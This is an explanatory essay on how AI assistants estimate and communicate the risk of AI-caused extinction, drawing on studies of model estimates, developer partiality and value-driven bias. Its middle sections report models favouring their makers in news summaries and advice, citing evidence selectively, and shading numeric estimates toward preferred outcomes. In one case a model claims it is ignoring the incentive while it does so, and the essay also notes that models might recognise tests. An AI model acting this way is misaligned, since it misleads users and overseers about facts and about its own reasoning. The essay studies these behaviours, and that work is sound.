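Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers the 2023 survey question, word for word. The models gave a probability, a 90% confidence range, the most likely of four causes, and a short explanation. Kauk collected the answers on 6 November 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Each model answered five times at every level of step-by-step reasoning it offered, without web access or a system prompt.

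| | 1,321 AI researchers | 241 models |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 10.0% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| Standard deviation | 23.0 points | 4.6 points |

The models' answers differed from one another far less than the researchers' did. Using the mean of five answers for each model slightly exaggerates this difference. Kauk's reliability figures imply that single answers would have a standard deviation of about 5.8 points, still only a quarter of the researchers'.

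More expensive models gave higher estimates. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for models priced at $0.03 per million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads) to 13.2% for models priced at $16. Expensive models tend to be more capable, but price is an imperfect measure of capability. Models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than American ones, though the overall differences between regions could be due to chance.

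Newer models' estimates were closer together, but no higher or lower overall. The standard deviation was 5.5 points for models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 for those released since. The newer models' ranges also showed more uncertainty, because their upper ends were higher.

More reasoning barely changed the estimates but widened the range, mainly by raising the upper end. Compared with the medium level, the upper end was 2.7 points higher at maximum reasoning and 1.5 points lower without reasoning.

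Kauk warns that AI systems may convey "a consensus on AI risk that does not exist among humans". ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini learned from much of the same text, including the surveys and the estimates of people such as Hinton. If all three give a user an estimate of about 10%, the similarity may come from that shared text, but the user could reasonably think that three companies had studied the matter and reached the same conclusion. In 18% of the explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters, and they may have relied on these sources in other cases without mentioning them. Someone who has already read the surveys could then count them twice by treating a model's estimate as new evidence.

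Expensive models might also give higher estimates because they assess AI's abilities more accurately. Kauk cites early evidence that models can partly predict their own performance, such as which questions they will answer correctly. This could explain the higher estimates if the predictions improve with capability. However, the models might just have memorized more of what people have published. Kauk suggests testing this by training a model without published estimates and by checking whether models' risk estimates rise with their measured capabilities.

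The study used one English prompt and required a number, so it doesn't show how a chatbot responds when a worried user asks in their own words. Kauk also points out that the survey question and its published answers may have been in the training data, and that a model's output isn't a belief. Single answers were also fairly noisy. Only about half of their variation reflected lasting differences between models and settings, so a user who gets 7% from one assistant and 12% from another has learned little about how the two differ.

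Wording probably matters even more for the causes that models name. In Kauk's study, 88% of answers at default settings named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause, 10% named competitive pressure, and almost none named malicious use. A comparison by Business Insider appears to give the opposite result. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI回答如何毁灭人类，杀手机器人被排在最后* (2026), Business Insider asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok to rank the ways AI might cause human extinction. All four rated human misuse of AI a more pressing threat than an attack by AI itself and ranked killer robots last or nearly last.

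The two results may be compatible, since misuse could be the more urgent danger even if loss of control is more likely to kill everyone. Gemini ranked loss of control as the most likely AI disaster. Four chatbots' answers to one journalist illustrate the problem but are too few to measure it. ChatGPT also told Business Insider that there is no consensus that AI-caused extinction is highly probable or inevitable. This is true, but it would also be true if every expert put the risk at 40%.

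### Whether models favour their makers

An assistant's answer about AI may also reflect its maker's interests. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models play down bad news about the companies that made them. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and gave them to 21 models, three from each company. Their 25 prompts included requests for a summary and questions about whether to cancel a subscription or regulate the company more strictly. Other models then scored each answer from 1 to 5 for tone, substance and whether it left anything out.

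A simple comparison of scores would be unfair, because some companies have worse scandals and some models are kinder to everyone. Finke and Casper therefore measured *partiality*, which allows for both. Put the scores on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is most favourable. Let *A* stand for the average scores given by a company's own models and *B* for those given by other companies' models. If the other models are impartial, the partiality of the company's models is roughly

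$$\theta=(A_{\text{own stories}}-A_{\text{other stories}})-(B_{\text{own stories}}-B_{\text{other stories}}),$$

where "own stories" are those about the company being tested. Suppose its models average 0.50 on those stories and 0.45 on the rest, while other companies' models average 0.35 and 0.45 on the same two groups. The partiality is 0.05 − (−0.10), or 0.15. The full analysis also adjusted for the prompt and for the model that did the scoring.

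| Company | Partiality | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 |

Finke and Casper found that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI favoured their makers, but found no evidence that models from Alibaba, Meta and Google did. On the original five-point scale, the effect was about 0.6 points for xAI and 0.15 for OpenAI. Nobody would notice the smaller effects in a single conversation, but they could matter across millions of conversations. The study included few stories about DeepSeek and Alibaba, so the results for those two companies may not apply well to other news.

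Anthropic's models show one way such a bias can work. A keyword search suggested that they doubted whether the story was genuine in 22% of answers about Anthropic but only 9% of answers about other companies. Doubting a surprising report is often sensible, especially when it describes events after the model's knowledge cutoff, but the main results hardly changed when Finke and Casper allowed for cutoffs. An assistant that applied the same uneven scepticism to safety research could dismiss a study of its own flaws and accept an equally good study of a competitor's.

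Finke and Casper don't know what caused the partiality. A company could have trained it into a model deliberately or by accident, for example by training on its employees' writing. A model might also have developed a goal of protecting its maker on its own. Each of the four companies' newest model was its least partial. This could mean that the problem is shrinking, or that newer models are better at recognising a test. With only three models per company, it could also be a coincidence.

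Two Claude models sometimes disclosed that Anthropic had made them and said users should therefore be sceptical of their answers. No other model in the study did this. Users who see this disclosure can trust the answer less, but they can't tell from it how much less.

Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, looked for bias in forecasts and advice. In one test, a user considering an investment in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to burst within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. Results were similar when the company's name was only a tag on a tweet and the question was whether any company would reach human-level AI with language models. This makes it less likely that the differences arose because the models were legitimately considering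 the named company's prospects.

A bias can also affect which evidence a model mentions. In another test, a user asked for research on whether to leave an interesting job for a better-paid but duller one. A 2001 paper describes how employees make their jobs more meaningful, which is a reason not to worry about a dull job. Claude Fable 5 cited this paper in 50% of answers when Anthropic was offering the new job, but in only 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. It mentioned a possible conflict of interest in 55% of answers in the first case and 6% in the second. An assistant could be similarly selective about citing worried or sceptical AI experts without saying anything false.

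The two studies agree about Anthropic but differ about OpenAI, whose models favoured the company in the news stories but not in the forecasts or career advice. OpenAI's effect was the smallest of the four in Finke and Casper's study, so a different test could easily miss it. Defending a company against criticism may also reveal a bias that forecasting doesn't. When Betley and colleagues had a GPT-based agent grade answers labelled with different models' names, it favoured an OpenAI model over an Anthropic one, but on only one of two sets of questions. The studies differ little on Google, since its estimate in the first study was also slightly negative. Betley and colleagues warn against using their tests to rank companies, because they developed most of the tests on Claude models first.

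### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to reassure

Neither study covered extinction, and it isn't obvious which answer on that question would favour the developer. A company might want its assistant to play down the danger to avoid strict laws, lawsuits and frightened customers. It might also gain from playing the danger up. Guerrero-Saade mentions recruitment, and a technology that its makers call powerful enough to end the world may impress investors. A large company could also welcome expensive safety rules that smaller rivals can't afford.

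An assistant's 10% might be biased in either direction, so users can't know whether to raise or lower it and can only treat it as less certain. Swapping company names, as Betley and colleagues did, would reveal whether a model favours one company over another. A developer could ask its model about the danger from its own systems and from a competitor's, then compare the answers. But if every developer gains from the same answer, all their models could share a bias towards it, which this comparison wouldn't detect. The close agreement in Kauk's study doesn't rule out such a shared bias.

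A better test would be to ask a model the survey question before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. If its estimate fell from 20% to 10%, the developer should explain why. The change wouldn't prove that the developer had acted in its own interest, because this training can also correct errors, but it would give outsiders something specific to investigate.

Models may also distort estimates for reasons unrelated to their makers. Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. They told the models that an estimate on one side of a threshold would trigger a donation to a good cause, while an estimate on the other side would trigger a donation to a bad cause. An unbiased model's estimates would favor the good cause half the time. Those of the most biased models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did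 so about 90% of the time, compared with about 58% for GPT-5.6. In one case, the good cause would benefit if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and kept revising its estimate until it reached 36 million, while insisting that it was ignoring the donations.

A model that acts to bring about good outcomes could treat extinction the same way. It might raise its estimate if a high figure seemed likely to make people more careful, or lower it if the figure seemed likely to cause despair. A developer could check for this by telling the model in some conversations that a regulator will read its estimate, and in others that an anxious teenager will. The model can be gentler with the teenager, but it should give both the same probability.

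### Answering "Could AI kill everyone?"

Under a deference policy, an assistant might say, "In a survey of AI researchers, the median estimate was 5%." That is accurate but omits that some researchers said 0% and others said 70%. The assistant could just as well defer to the International AI Safety Report and say, "Today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control," which many users would take as a no. The policy fails here because the answer depends largely on the choice of whom to defer to, and the user never sees that choice.

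An assistant that lists views neutrally might answer, "Some researchers warn that AI could cause human extinction, while others call this science fiction." *How AI thinks it might end humans* (Cribb, 2026) includes a similar reply from ChatGPT, which calls extinction a possible future risk and adds that experts disagree about its likelihood. A user can't tell from such a reply whether experts mostly say 1% or 50%. The first answer also leaves out the typical researcher in the 2023 survey, who, at 5%, neither predicts doom nor dismisses the risk as science fiction.

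Under a direct-assessment policy, an assistant could answer, "Yes, it could. I'd put the chance at about 10%." This is clear and easy to remember, but the figure probably repeats what people have written, and other assistants would give a similar one. Models have also done poorly on related judgments, such as telling which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Nobody can check the estimate against past cases, and the user can't see whether the maker's interests influenced it.

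Separate reporting takes longer:

> It's possible that AI will cause human extinction, and experts disagree a lot about how likely that is. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, half put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 5% or less, but about one in twenty said 70% or more. Skilled forecasters have given much lower figures than specialists. An expert report from 2026 found that today's systems can't escape human control, but that doesn't settle whether later ones could. The main worry is that companies will build systems far more capable than people before anyone knows how to control them. The main reason for doubt is that nobody has described in convincing detail how such a system would kill everyone. I think the risk is real and worth serious precautions, but I don't have a good basis for a number, and any I gave would mostly repeat what other people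 have written. A company that sells AI made me, so I suggest comparing this answer with sources that have no stake in the question.

In this answer, the assistant gives the range of opinion, dates its evidence and tells the user not to count the assistant as another expert. The answer could still be biased, because the assistant chose which survey, report and arguments to include. To reassure people, an assistant could lead with the superforecasters and leave out the researchers who said 70%, without saying anything false. A developer can reduce this risk by letting outsiders with different views choose the sources and by publishing the list. The developer would have to update the list often, since a 2023 survey predates nearly all the models in Kauk's study.

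The answer is also too long for many users, and a frightened user may need something shorter: "Nobody knows. Most AI researchers think it's unlikely, but many take it seriously, and today's systems can't do it." The 2023 survey's median of 5% supports "unlikely". The experiments on consensus messages about AI didn't test how people react to such an answer.

Disagreement about the probability matters less when an assistant is deciding whether to mention the danger than when someone asks it what to do. The loss would be so large that even a tenth of the researchers' median estimate would justify a warning when the subject is relevant, such as when a user asks about AI policy. But a person choosing a career or a government setting safety rules might act differently at 0.5% than at 16%, so the assistant should tell them which decisions depend on the figure instead of choosing a figure for them.
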